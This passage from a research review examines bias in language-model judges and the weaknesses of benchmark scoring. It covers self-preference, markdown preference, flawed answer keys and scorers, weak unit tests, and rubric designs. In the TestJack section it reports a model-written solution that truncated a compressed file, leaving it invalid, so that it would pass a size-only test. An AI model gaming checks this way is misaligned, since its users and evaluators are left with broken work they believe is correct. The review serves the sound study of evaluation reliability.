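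An edit can also make an answer less attractive to every judge, including the model that wrote it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* therefore compares how each edit affects that model's votes with how it affects other judges' votes. An edit that mostly changes the votes of the model that wrote the answer is better evidence of self-preference and a better remedy for it.

*Beyond the Surface* tested a much larger change, in which a separate model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote both responses in the same style before the judge saw them. The excess wins that the basic version of Llama-3.1-8B gave its own responses fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points when the new style was "attractive". For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they fell from 8.4 to 5.9 points when the style was humorous.

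Rewriting may have reduced the judge's excess of wins for a reason unrelated to self-preference. Suppose a weak judge guesses, giving itself 50% of the wins when its answers deserve 31%, an excess of 19 points. If rewriting repairs some clumsy answers, so that its answers now deserve 43%, the excess falls to 7 points although the judge is still guessing. The researchers checked that rewriting left the meaning mostly intact, but they used responses from a much stronger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose answers needed less repair.

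They also examined attention, the weights that control how much each part of a text contributes to a model's calculations, in two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Each version gave more attention to its own responses than the other version gave to those same responses. This fits with self-preference, but a judge can also give a passage more attention because it is good, bad or unusual.

Activation steering changes the judge instead of the text. Researchers add a set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes a text. This pushes the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. *Breaking the Mirror* separated a judge's justified votes for its own text from unjustified ones and used steering vectors to discourage the unjustified ones. The method worked in up to 97% of cases, but it also made the judge unstable where a vote for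 its own text was legitimate. The vectors may therefore have acted on a general tendency to vote for its own text, and their success does not show where that tendency comes from.

### The preference for markdown

A judge can favour its own text because it prefers a style that it happens to use. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured one such preference by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write 50 pairs of responses with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Five judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The style score is the share of votes for markdown minus the share for prose. The last column covers a sample of 30 pairs that two people also judged.

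| Judge | Style score | Chose markdown in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% |
| Two people | not measured | 57% |

The human figure is a weak baseline. It comes from only two people, one of them Soumik. The two chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time and agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Soumik puts the margin of error at about 13 points, so the true human rate could be as high as 70%, close to Llama's 73%. The difference from the human rate is much more certain for the two Gemini models.

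Some of the preference may also be reasonable. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics, where headings and lists can make the steps easier to follow. For creative writing, Claude had no preference and Gemini 2.5 Pro had only a slight one (+0.25).

One model wrote both versions, so authorship cannot explain the result. Soumik did not measure how often the judges use markdown or how predictable it is to them, so the link from style bias to self-preference is an inference.

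### Benchmarks that favour the model that wrote them

A model that writes the test questions can gain an advantage before any judging begins. Even a perfect judge would not remove this advantage, because the model actually performs better on its own questions. The problem is that those questions do not represent the task fairly.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured this in machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of several languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated every text into English. A separate scoring program ranked the translations, and the researchers compared each model's rank on its own texts with its average rank on the other models' texts.

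In a ranking with three places, Gemini placed 0.12 ranks higher on translations of its own texts, GPT-4.1 0.24 higher and Claude 0.09 higher. When the model that had written the texts also judged the translations, the advantage grew to 0.26 for Gemini, 0.29 for GPT-4.1 and 0.55 for Claude, and every model ranked itself first on average.

Xu and colleagues found two ways a model's texts can be easier for that model to translate. A model that writes a text together with a reference translation seems to avoid material it cannot translate. Gemini's error score on its Bemba texts was 8.49 when it wrote only the texts, but 2.73 when it also wrote the translations. Each model also repeats its own patterns, and its texts resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts, even when the topics differed. In the extreme case, 22.3% of Gemini's texts contained many repeated phrases. Models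 translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did.

To test the effect of repetition, the researchers compared the 50 most varied and the 50 least varied texts from each set of 200. GPT-4.1's advantage was 0.30 ranks on its least varied texts and 0.20 on its most varied ones. Claude had an advantage of 0.21 on its least varied texts and a disadvantage of 0.05 on its most varied ones. Variety therefore reduced the advantage, but did not remove it for GPT-4.1 or Gemini.

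The advantage was small or absent when the models wrote the texts in English and translated them into Bemba or Aymara, probably because their English is more varied. The researchers also had models write chatbot prompts and judge the replies. Gemini's advantage was 0.02 ranks with English prompts and 0.39 with Bemba ones, and Claude's also grew. GPT-4.1's was about the same in both languages (0.21 and 0.22), so a benchmark written in English is not necessarily neutral.

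### Do people and judges make the same mistakes?

Low perplexity for a language model is roughly like ease of reading for a person. Human reviewers and LLM judges may both rate text higher because its wording is familiar, even when it is no better. If so, both could accept a false answer written in smooth, conventional prose.

People and LLM judges share some preferences, but the strength of those preferences differs. Voters in public arenas tend to choose answers with lists and bold text, and most of Soumik's judges strongly favoured markdown. Four of those judges chose markdown more often than the two people in that study did. In Wataoka and colleagues' data, people's choices depended less on perplexity than most judges' choices did. These studies measured which answer people and judges preferred, not whether they accepted a false one.

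The idea that the same wording misleads both people and LLM judges is an inference. A standard legal clause can be highly predictable to a language model but tiring for a person to read, and repetitive text is predictable but badly written. Readability had almost no association with votes in the French arena, and people seem to miss errors mainly because a confident answer takes effort to check. To test the idea directly, researchers would need to give people and LLM judges the same false answers in more and less predictable wording, and record which ones each group accepted.

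If people and judges do share the bias, human labels will hide part of it. Suppose a judge's own response is the smoother but worse one in 100 pairs. People choose it in 30 of them, and the judge chooses it in those 30 and in 20 more. Measured against the human choices, the judge makes 20 errors in the 70 pairs where people chose the better response, a rate of 29%, but its real error rate is 50% because it chose the worse response in 50 of the 100 pairs.

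## Which judgements can be left to deterministic checks?

Code can check whether an answer has the required form, matches the key, passes a set of tests or quotes words that occur in a source. Deciding whether the key is right, the tests cover the whole task or the quoted words support the answer requires other methods. Fluent prose does not affect the results of deterministic checks, which makes them valuable if the same wording misleads both people and LLM judges. However, a badly designed check can still score most answers incorrectly.

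### What a pass proves

| Check | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and format | The answer has the required fields in the required form | Whether the contents are true |
| Duplicates | No other question has the same or nearly the same text | Whether a differently worded question asks the same thing |
| Exact or normalised match | The answer equals the key, apart from permitted differences in notation | Whether the key is right |
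| Recomputed numbers | The formula and inputs give the stated result | Whether they are the right formula and inputs |
| Unit tests | A program behaves correctly on the tested inputs | How it behaves on other inputs |
| Quotation | The quoted words occur in the source | Whether they support the answer |

Some projects use language models even for checks that code could do. Amiruddin, in *Benchmarking and Standardization of Evaluation Protocols*, has LLM judges check schema conformity and numerical consistency along with tone and factuality. Code is cheaper and more consistent for schema conformity and for many of the numerical checks.

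*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audits nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules to cases such as tax returns. Its examples show how each check can leave an error in place.

A format check needs a rule for scoring answers that fail it. The official scoring code for ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, leaves a question out of the average if the model's answer is missing. When Xiao and Cai required answers in JSON, a structured data format, Gemma 4 31B gave no usable answer to 53 of 285 questions. The official code scored it at 58.0%, about level with Haiku 5.5 (58.6%), which answered every question. Counting missing answers as zero lowered Gemma's score to 47.2%.

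A search for duplicates can prove that a benchmark has inconsistent labels. In PolicyGuardBench, where models decide whether an AI agent broke a policy, Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of records with identical text and conflicting labels. No judge that gives identical text the same label can match all of them, though the search does not show which labels are wrong. Paraphrases are harder to find. In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) compared sequences of characters to look for overlap between their programming tasks and two older benchmarks, and they acknowledge that this would miss a task that had been reworded.

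Recomputing a number with the program that produced it repeats the program's mistakes. In RuleArena Tax, the instructions require entering zero if a certain subtraction gives a negative result, but the program that generated the answer keys omits this step. Correcting it changed 27 of 300 keys. Checking only the total can also miss an error in the method. In one case from another benchmark, the law allows a $2,000 exemption for a taxpayer, Alice, and another for her dependent father, Bob. The reference program leaves out Alice and counts Bob twice, so it still gets the correct total of $4,000.

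A genuine quotation can contradict the answer. One ConditionalQA question asks whether a company may make 25 people redundant without holding a consultation. The benchmark's answer is yes, although the guidance includes the sentence "You should always consult employees in a redundancy situation." If that sentence were quoted as evidence for the answer, a check that it occurs in the guidance would pass.

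### Checks that reject correct answers

Truong and colleagues found a scorer that was too strict, accepting "$7" but not "$7.00". A dollar sign, a space or a number written as a word can cause the same problem. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, a 2025 paper on prompt sensitivity, the answer "Fifty years" scores only 0.5 for word overlap with the reference answer "50 years".

Xiao and Cai found a much more damaging case in the tax questions of LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning. The scorer is supposed to accept any amount within about 10% of the key:

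|p / (r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1

Here p is the model's tax amount and r is the correct amount. The scorer deletes decimal points before extracting p, so when r is $259,487, it rejects "$259,487.00", which becomes 25,948,700, and accepts "$2,594.87", which becomes 259,487. It also rejects every answer when the correct tax is zero, because p would have to lie between 0.09 and 0.11 and the scorer extracts only whole numbers.

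This scorer accepted 8 or 9 of the 96 answers from each of three models. Correcting both faults raised that to 87 to 91 for the same answers and moved GPT6 Luna from first of the three to last.

A strict matcher is unaffected by eloquence, but it can still score two equally correct answers differently because they are worded differently. It favours models that happen to phrase answers the way the answer key does.

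Normalisation reduces this problem by converting answers to a common form before comparing them. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, accepts a multiple-choice answer as a letter, the full text of the option, or both. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) requires exact values for counts in financial reports, two decimal places for amounts per share and one for percentages, unless the question asks for something else. A researcher checks the source when the correct verdict remains unclear.

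A deterministic checker's configuration can greatly affect how many correct answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit that tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on the same correct answers, each a rewritten version of the answer key. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Looser rules can also accept wrong answers. One checker in the audit accepted answers that were off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or more.

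### Tests that accept faulty programs

Unit tests usually make the opposite error and accept faulty repairs. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes passing the developers' tests as necessary but not sufficient for a correct repair. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites, in which a faulty repair to the function escape() passes every test because the tests check only that function's output. They never run urlize(), another function that the repair should have taken into account.

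*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with recent models, using 4,487 solutions that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks. For each solution, an AI agent listed what the task required and wrote new tests for requirements that the solution might violate. The researchers kept a new test only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it. When a model's solution failed such a test, a second agent checked whether the task had asked for the behaviour being tested.

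This process found violations in 1,545 of the 4,487 solutions (34.4%). The share was 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% for DeepSWE, which supplied most of the solutions. It was 53.6% for SWE-Marathon, though the sample included only 28 solutions from that benchmark. Across all attempts, including those that failed the official tests, the success rate fell from 50.6% to 33.2%.

One DeepSWE task required a compressed file to be smaller than a comparison file. If the compressed file was not smaller, the model's code truncated it to one byte less than the comparison file, which made the compressed file invalid. The official test compared only the sizes.

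Language models decided what each task required, so the 34.4% depends partly on their judgement. But every violation comes with a test that anyone can rerun.

Siddeeq and colleagues had a human auditor try to write incorrect programs that would pass the tests, and the auditor succeeded in 59 of 138 tasks. Other tests were too strict, and 28 tasks tested behaviour that the description never mentioned. After repairing the tasks, the researchers regraded 1,890 stored programs. The overall pass rate barely changed (91.0% to 91.2%) because 83 programs went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. But the gap between the best and worst models roughly doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points. A stable average pass rate is therefore poor evidence that the tests are sound.

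### Removing cues before judging

Code can also remove markdown, model names and phrases such as "As an assistant made by ..." before a judge reads the text. This limits what can influence the judge, such as the markdown that several LLM judges prefer, but it isn't a check because it doesn't verify or reject answers.

Cleaning an answer can damage its content. *perturber* (2026), a tool for making controlled changes to text, includes a step that strips markdown, and its documentation warns that losing emphasis and structure can remove useful cues. Stripping markdown can also change the meaning, for example by turning "2\*3\*4" into "234", because asterisks mark italics. It is safer to run tests and numerical checks on the original answer and give the judge a cleaned copy. Quotation checks still need some normalisation, because an exact search treats curly and straight quotation marks as different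 characters.

Removing names and formatting does not make a text anonymous. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) tested 12 models from five companies with instructions to write plain prose. Markdown almost disappeared, but em dashes remained, at rates that differed between companies. Removing names and formatting also leaves the wording unchanged, so a judge that favours familiar phrases can still favour its own text.

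### A study of Indian financial rules

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested how much a ranking depends on the scoring rule. Twelve models answered 406 questions about Indian financial regulations. Of these, 62 asked whether two passages contradicted each other, and code scored each answer by its first word, yes or no. The other 344 concerned interpretation, calculation and dates.

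For those 344, the strict scorer accepted an answer that passed any of three checks, tried in this order: an exact match ignoring case and punctuation, a similarity of at least 0.72 between the words, and the same set of numbers. It could still reject "50%" when the key was "fifty per cent".

Pall then had phi4-mini, a small Microsoft model unrelated to the 12 under test, judge all 4,128 answers (344 questions times 12 models). Pall told it to accept different formatting, extra working, paraphrases and rounding within 1%. An earlier judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was one of the tested models and had assessed only 874 answers that the strict scorer had rejected.

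The strict scorer and phi4-mini produced very different rankings. The last column below shows a third rule, which accepts an answer if either of them does.

| Model | Strict scorer | phi4-mini | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% | 89.7% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7% | 88.7% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 94.8% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1% | 92.4% | 98.0% |

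Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from tenth place to first when phi4-mini replaced the strict scorer. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the same score but fell from first place to third from last as other models overtook it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill was last under the strict scorer and tied for first under the "either" rule, which can only raise scores. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the strict and phi4-mini rankings was −0.27, which is not significantly different from zero.

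To see which judge was more reliable, Pall checked 238 items by hand. On 64 control items, chosen mostly from cases where the scoring methods agreed, Pall reached the same verdict 89.1% of the time. Gemini and phi4-mini disagreed on the other 174, and Pall sided with Gemini on 99 of them (56.9%) and with phi4-mini on 75. If each judge were equally likely to be right, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. Two other people assessed 62 of the disputed answers without knowing either judge's verdict. One sided with Gemini on 51.6% and the other on 53.2%.

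These percentages describe only the disputed answers, not either judge's overall accuracy. But they make DeepSeek-R1-Distill's first place doubtful, because Pall rejected seven of the ten disputed answers that phi4-mini had accepted from that model.

phi4-mini also applied its instructions inconsistently. Allowing rounding should never lower a score, yet it accepted 94.3% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers when told to require exact numbers and 88.7% when told to allow 1%. Code with a wider tolerance cannot accept fewer answers.

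Pall does not treat any of the rules as the correct one. The strict score is useful to someone whose software has to read the answers, and the judge's score is an imperfect estimate of how many answers are right in substance.

### One question through five checks

One of Pall's questions asks when a set of regulations came into force, given that they were published on 1 September 2014 and took effect ninety days later. The answer key gives 30 November 2014. DeepSeek-R1-Distill answered "November 29, 2014". Suppose the model also had to show its calculation and quote the relevant rule, and did both.

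| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Format | The answer, calculation and quotation are all present, and the answer is a valid date |
| Duplicates | No other question has the same text |
| Normalised match | The dates become 2014-11-29 and 2014-11-30, which differ by one day |
| Recomputed number | 1 September plus 90 days is 30 November, which agrees with the key |
| Quotation | The quoted rule occurs in the regulations |

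The type of match matters because a word-overlap score can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. The wrong date "November 29 2014" shares two of its three words with the answer key, so it would score 0.67, while the correct answer "Fifty years" would score only 0.5.

Code cannot decide whether the regulation counts the day of publication. If 1 September is day one, the ninetieth day is 29 November, and both the key and the recomputation are wrong. Pall treats the model's answer as an arithmetic slip, but a person or an LLM judge has to read the rule to decide how it counts days. They do not have to read the model's explanation, so its style cannot influence them.

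### When only easily checked questions survive

Benchmark builders can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping only questions that code can score, but this changes what the benchmark measures. For example, if a benchmark has 600 questions with numerical answers and 400 that ask for explanations, keeping only the numerical questions means it no longer tests how well a model explains things.

| | Numerical questions | Explanations | All 1,000 questions |
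|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 74% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Dropping the explanations puts Model A first, even if the code scores every remaining answer perfectly.

The loss is unlikely to be even across subjects. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science. *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested a rule-based checker on 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, and the checker accepted 22.2% of them. It did worst on lists and free text, and it did worse in physics and engineering than in economics, where more answers are multiple choice. Gemini may have accepted some wrong answers, but a benchmark builder who kept only the questions this checker handled well would lose many of the physics and engineering questions.

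Coding benchmarks select tasks in a similar way. Siddeeq and colleagues included only tasks that had a compact solution and that tests could score without outside services. Their reference solutions average about 20 lines. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) began with 1,144 tasks and kept 619 after removing those that had weak tests or were too easy for current systems. These filters make the scores more reliable, but neither set represents software work as a whole.

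Builders can keep the other questions by matching the scoring method to the type of answer. *JFinBench* (2026), built from Japanese financial certification exams, scores multiple-choice questions by pattern matching and forms blank by blank. GPT-5.1 judges the short answers and essays, and regrading with Claude Opus 5.5 gave similar scores. Reporting code-scored and judge-scored questions separately would show readers whether a model's rank depends on the judge.

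## Does judging one quality at a time reduce bias?

Judging one quality at a time can reduce self-preference, but the reduction varies widely between judges. A judge asked only about correctness can still favour its own wrong answers. Giving the judge a correct worked solution to compare with the text helps more reliably.

### Three ways to ask

Evaluators hope that judging one quality at a time will reduce the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality spreads to ratings of others. Hosking and colleagues suspected something similar in their crowdworkers. Yang and colleagues describe how a single cue, such as an LLM judge's own formatting habits, could raise the judge's scores for accuracy, depth and logic together.

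Evaluators try to prevent this by splitting the verdict into criteria, and they have three ways of doing so.

| Design | What the judge does | Calls for five criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric prompt | Reads a list of criteria, usually scores each one, and gives an overall verdict | 1 |
| Forced-choice prompt | Chooses the better of two answers on each criterion | 1 |
| Separate calls | Answers a question about one criterion, with no record of its other verdicts | 5 |

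The number of calls matters because a language model's output depends on its context, meaning everything it has read and written so far. Suppose a judge has just written that answer A is clearer than answer B. In a rubric or forced-choice prompt, the chance that it will also call A more accurate is

P(A more accurate | question, both answers, "A is clearer")

In a separate call, it is

P(A more accurate | question, both answers)

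If the first probability is higher, the verdict on clarity has influenced the verdict on accuracy. Only separate calls rule this out, so only they produce single-axis judges in the strict sense. A precaution that needs fewer calls is to have the judge write its accuracy verdict first, so that no earlier verdict can influence it.

With separate calls, however, the accuracy judge still reads the same polished answer, and the polish can directly affect its score. Asking about accuracy separately was not enough to prevent this among Wu and Aji's crowdworkers either.

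### Forced choices on five criteria

Yang and colleagues tried a forced-choice prompt on the four judges that had favoured their own responses most: LongCat-Flash-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. Each judge had to choose the better of two equally good responses on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of these five choices was supposed to decide the winner. The researchers then recalculated self-preference.

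Self-preference fell in all four judges when they judged one quality at a time, by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09, still slightly above Yang and colleagues' threshold of 0.08 for a biased judge. If the 31.5% is an average of the four percentages, self-preference in the other three judges fell by only about 19% on average. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before choosing worked less well, and sometimes slightly increased self-preference.

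The judges remained about as good at recognising a clearly better response. They may still have become less consistent when the two responses were equally good, and that alone would lower the score. Suppose a judge chooses its own response in both orders in 60% of pairs, against a baseline of 40%, for a score of 0.20. If a new prompt makes a quarter of the choices in both groups depend on the order, the rates drop to 45% and 30%, and the score drops to 0.15. Self-preference seems to have fallen by 25%, but the judge still chooses its own response 1.5 times as often as the baseline.

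The prompt that Yang and colleagues print also differs from the method they describe. It has the judge consider the five criteria, then decide "based on overall quality" and output a single letter. A judge that follows it does not write down a choice for each criterion, so nobody can count the votes. The experiment is evidence that mentioning five criteria can reduce self-preference, but it does not show that voting on them caused the reduction.

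Four judges are also a small sample, and one of them, Gemma 3 12B, had failed the researchers' competence test. It recognised the better response in 78% of clear cases, below the 80% threshold. The four did not include any judge that undervalued its own responses, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. A prompt that simply lowered every judge's score would make those judges more biased.

### When clarity outvotes accuracy

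A majority vote gives clarity as much weight as accuracy, so a wrong answer can win. A question from *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) can illustrate this. Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two. What expense should her accounts for 2023 show? The lease costs $21,000, or $10,500 a year, and it covers nine months of 2023, so the expense is $10,500 × 9/12 = $7,875.

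Suppose answer A gives $3,000, the amount that Abigail paid in 2023, in a well-organised page about lease accounting. Answer B gives $7,875 and one line of working. A judge could reasonably make these choices:

| Criterion | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A | Both address the question, but the judge has to pick one, and A covers more of the topic |
| Accuracy | B | Only B gives the correct expense |
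| Depth | A | A explains the accounting rules |
| Logic | B | B's working leads to its result |
| Clarity | A | A has headings and full sentences |

Answer A wins three votes to two. Averaging scores can cause the same problem. An answer that gets 2 out of 5 for accuracy and 5 for each of the other four qualities averages 4.4, which beats the 4.2 average of an answer that gets 5 for accuracy and 4 for each of the others.

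An accuracy-first rule prevents an answer marked incorrect from winning on other criteria, such as fluency. The judge marks each answer as correct or incorrect. If only one is correct, it wins. If both are correct, the other criteria decide, and if both are wrong, neither wins. The judge has to answer a yes-or-no question about each answer, because having to pick the more accurate one produces a loser even when both are right.

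The accuracy-first rule depends heavily on one verdict. Suppose each of 100 pairs contains a plain correct answer and a polished wrong one, and the polished answer always wins on relevance, depth and clarity. A majority vote picks the wrong answer every time. Now suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones, and its two verdicts on a pair are independent. The accuracy-first rule gives these results:

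| Judge's verdicts | Pairs | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only the correct answer | 72 | Correct answer |
| Accepts both | 18 | Wrong answer, on the other criteria |
| Accepts only the wrong answer | 2 | Wrong answer |
| Rejects both | 8 | Neither |

The accuracy-first rule is a large improvement, but 20 wrong answers still win. In 18 of those cases, the judge missed the error and then chose the wrong answer for its presentation. If the judge also accepts its own wrong answers more often than other models', that bias carries over into the result. A benchmark that measures only correctness can drop the other criteria.

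### Criteria that move together

Voting on five criteria makes sense only if they measure different things. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four LLM judges compared models' responses with those of a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. They did this in one call and were told not to mix the criteria.

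In one set of comparisons, most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, averaged over the judges, where 1 means that two criteria give the same ranking. Either a halo effect or real differences in quality could explain this. The models ranged from GPT-4 down to OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022 that even a perfect judge would rank near the bottom on most criteria. Real differences in quality are a weaker explanation for high correlations between criteria that often conflict, such as completeness and conciseness.

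Feuer and colleagues also asked about correctness, conciseness and style in separate runs. The scores changed a lot, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. Leakage between verdicts in a shared prompt is therefore unlikely to be the main reason scores on the criteria agree so closely.

They then tested whether the criterion scores accounted for the overall verdicts, using an equation of this form:

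overall verdict ≈ b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₅c₅

Each c is the score on one criterion, and each w is the weight that best fits the judge's verdicts. The table shows how much of the variation in overall verdicts remained unexplained, even after the researchers added squares and products of the scores.

| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
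| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The judges seem to have based their overall verdicts partly on something that the criterion scores did not record. A halo effect alone would not produce these figures, because if one impression determined every score, it would also determine the overall verdict, and the equation would fit well.

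Some of the variation is unexplained because the judges had instructions to weigh the criteria differently for different tasks, which an equation with fixed weights cannot fully capture. Another cause is that the researchers could not extract about 13–17% of DeepSeek's scores in the runs without reasoning, and recorded those cases as no preference. This almost never happened with GPT-4o mini, but its criterion scores still left about a quarter of the variation unexplained.

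None of this is visible in the benchmark's final ranking. Once the benchmark converts the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, the same equation explains 99.8% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the judges' inconsistency. A simple safeguard is to have code calculate the overall verdict from the criterion scores using a published rule. The scores may still share a halo effect, but no unrecorded consideration can affect how they are combined.

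### Rubrics, reasoning and swapped order

Soumik, who measured the preference for markdown, also tested whether rubrics bring judges closer to human verdicts. Judges using the rubric scored accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5. They then chose a winner, but the scores did not have to determine their choice.

Soumik compared the rubric with two other changes to the basic prompt. One asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. The other showed each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the judge's two verdicts disagreed. A combined version used all three.

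Soumik's tests used 400 pairs of responses sampled from MT-Bench and 200 pairs from LLMBar. MT-Bench has ordinary requests and human preferences between the responses. LLMBar is designed to mislead judges by pairing a clearly better response with a superficially appealing one. Each cell below gives the change in agreement with the human labels, in percentage points, first for MT-Bench and then for LLMBar.

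| Judge | Rubric | Reasoning | Swapped order | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 / +0.5 | +0.2 / 0.0 | +0.7 / −7.5 | −0.5 / −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.0 / 0.0 | +7.2 / +13.0 | +0.8 / −4.0 | +11.5 / +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | −1.0 / −1.5 | +0.4 / +3.0 | +1.5 / −11.1 | +0.7 / −8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +2.2 / −8.0 | +1.0 / +4.0 | +3.0 / −6.5 | +4.5 / −13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.0 / +2.0 | +2.0 / +3.0 | +4.7 / −1.5 | +7.5 / +1.0 |

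The rubric by itself made little difference. None of its effects on MT-Bench was statistically significant, and its largest effect anywhere was to make Llama worse on LLMBar. Reasoning never lowered agreement, but only Claude improved much with it. Swapping the order helped on MT-Bench, where people had called 97 of the 400 pairs ties, but hurt on LLMBar, where one response is always better and a tie is therefore always wrong.

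Higher agreement with people did not always mean less bias. The combined prompt gave Claude its largest gain on MT-Bench, but it also raised Claude's style score from +0.68 to +0.73, which indicates a slightly stronger preference for markdown. Reasoning alone lowered that score to +0.49.

The combined prompt also made four of the five judges more favourable to answers that were longer but added no new facts. GPT-4o's score went from −0.04 to +0.28, where 0 means no preference about length. Criteria such as completeness and depth may encourage this, although reasoning without a rubric had nearly the same effect on GPT-4o (+0.26).

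### Separate calls against a single rubric

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, compared five ways of grading with a rubric. The simplest put the experts' rubric into one prompt. The other four had a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, used a separate model call for each required item, split the rubric into weighted subcriteria, or optimised the prompt automatically.

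Five judges graded four collections of texts that experts had already graded: school essays, biology answers, responses to harmful requests, and records of AI agents ordering DNA. The researchers measured error as the average distance between a judge's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale.

In tests on the biology answers and the agent records, the judge marked each required item 0 or 1 in a separate call, and the score was the sum of these marks. Each biology question had between 1 and 22 items. Lower numbers in the table are better.

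| Judge | Biology, one rubric | Biology, separate calls | Agents, one rubric | Agents, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

On biology, judging each quality in a separate call helped the three smaller judges and slightly hurt the two larger ones. On the agent records, it increased the error of all five. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria in one prompt, while larger ones can manage it.

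Weighted subcriteria produced more error than the single rubric for every judge on both the essays and the harmful requests. The report recommends the single rubric as the default.

That recommendation concerns accuracy and cost, and the experiment was not a good test of the halo effect. A biology answer either contains a required fact or doesn't, so its style can have little effect on the verdict. Experts' grades can also be biased by the halo effect, and a judge with the same bias will then appear more accurate. Students wrote the essays and Mistral-7B wrote the biology answers, so no judge graded its own work and self-preference could not appear.

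### A correct reference answer

Asking a judge to rate only accuracy helps little if the judge cannot tell what is accurate. Krumdick and colleagues had finance professionals write 160 questions with worked solutions, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators marked each answer correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged only whether the answers were correct.

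In one task, the judge had to pick which of two answers was correct. The table shows its agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, separately for questions the judge had itself answered correctly and those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, expert reference | Not solved, no reference | Not solved, own answer as reference | Not solved, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
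| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on questions it could not solve, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. Giving the judges an expert's solution recovered most of the loss. The reference sometimes mattered more than the choice of judge, since Qwen 2.5 7B with expert references could outperform GPT-4o without them.

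Newer judges can solve many more questions than these models could, but the problem returns whenever a benchmark is too hard for its judge. *Humanity's Last Exam* uses o3-mini to score answers, but o3-mini could solve only about an eighth of the questions itself, so its judgments depend heavily on the answer key.

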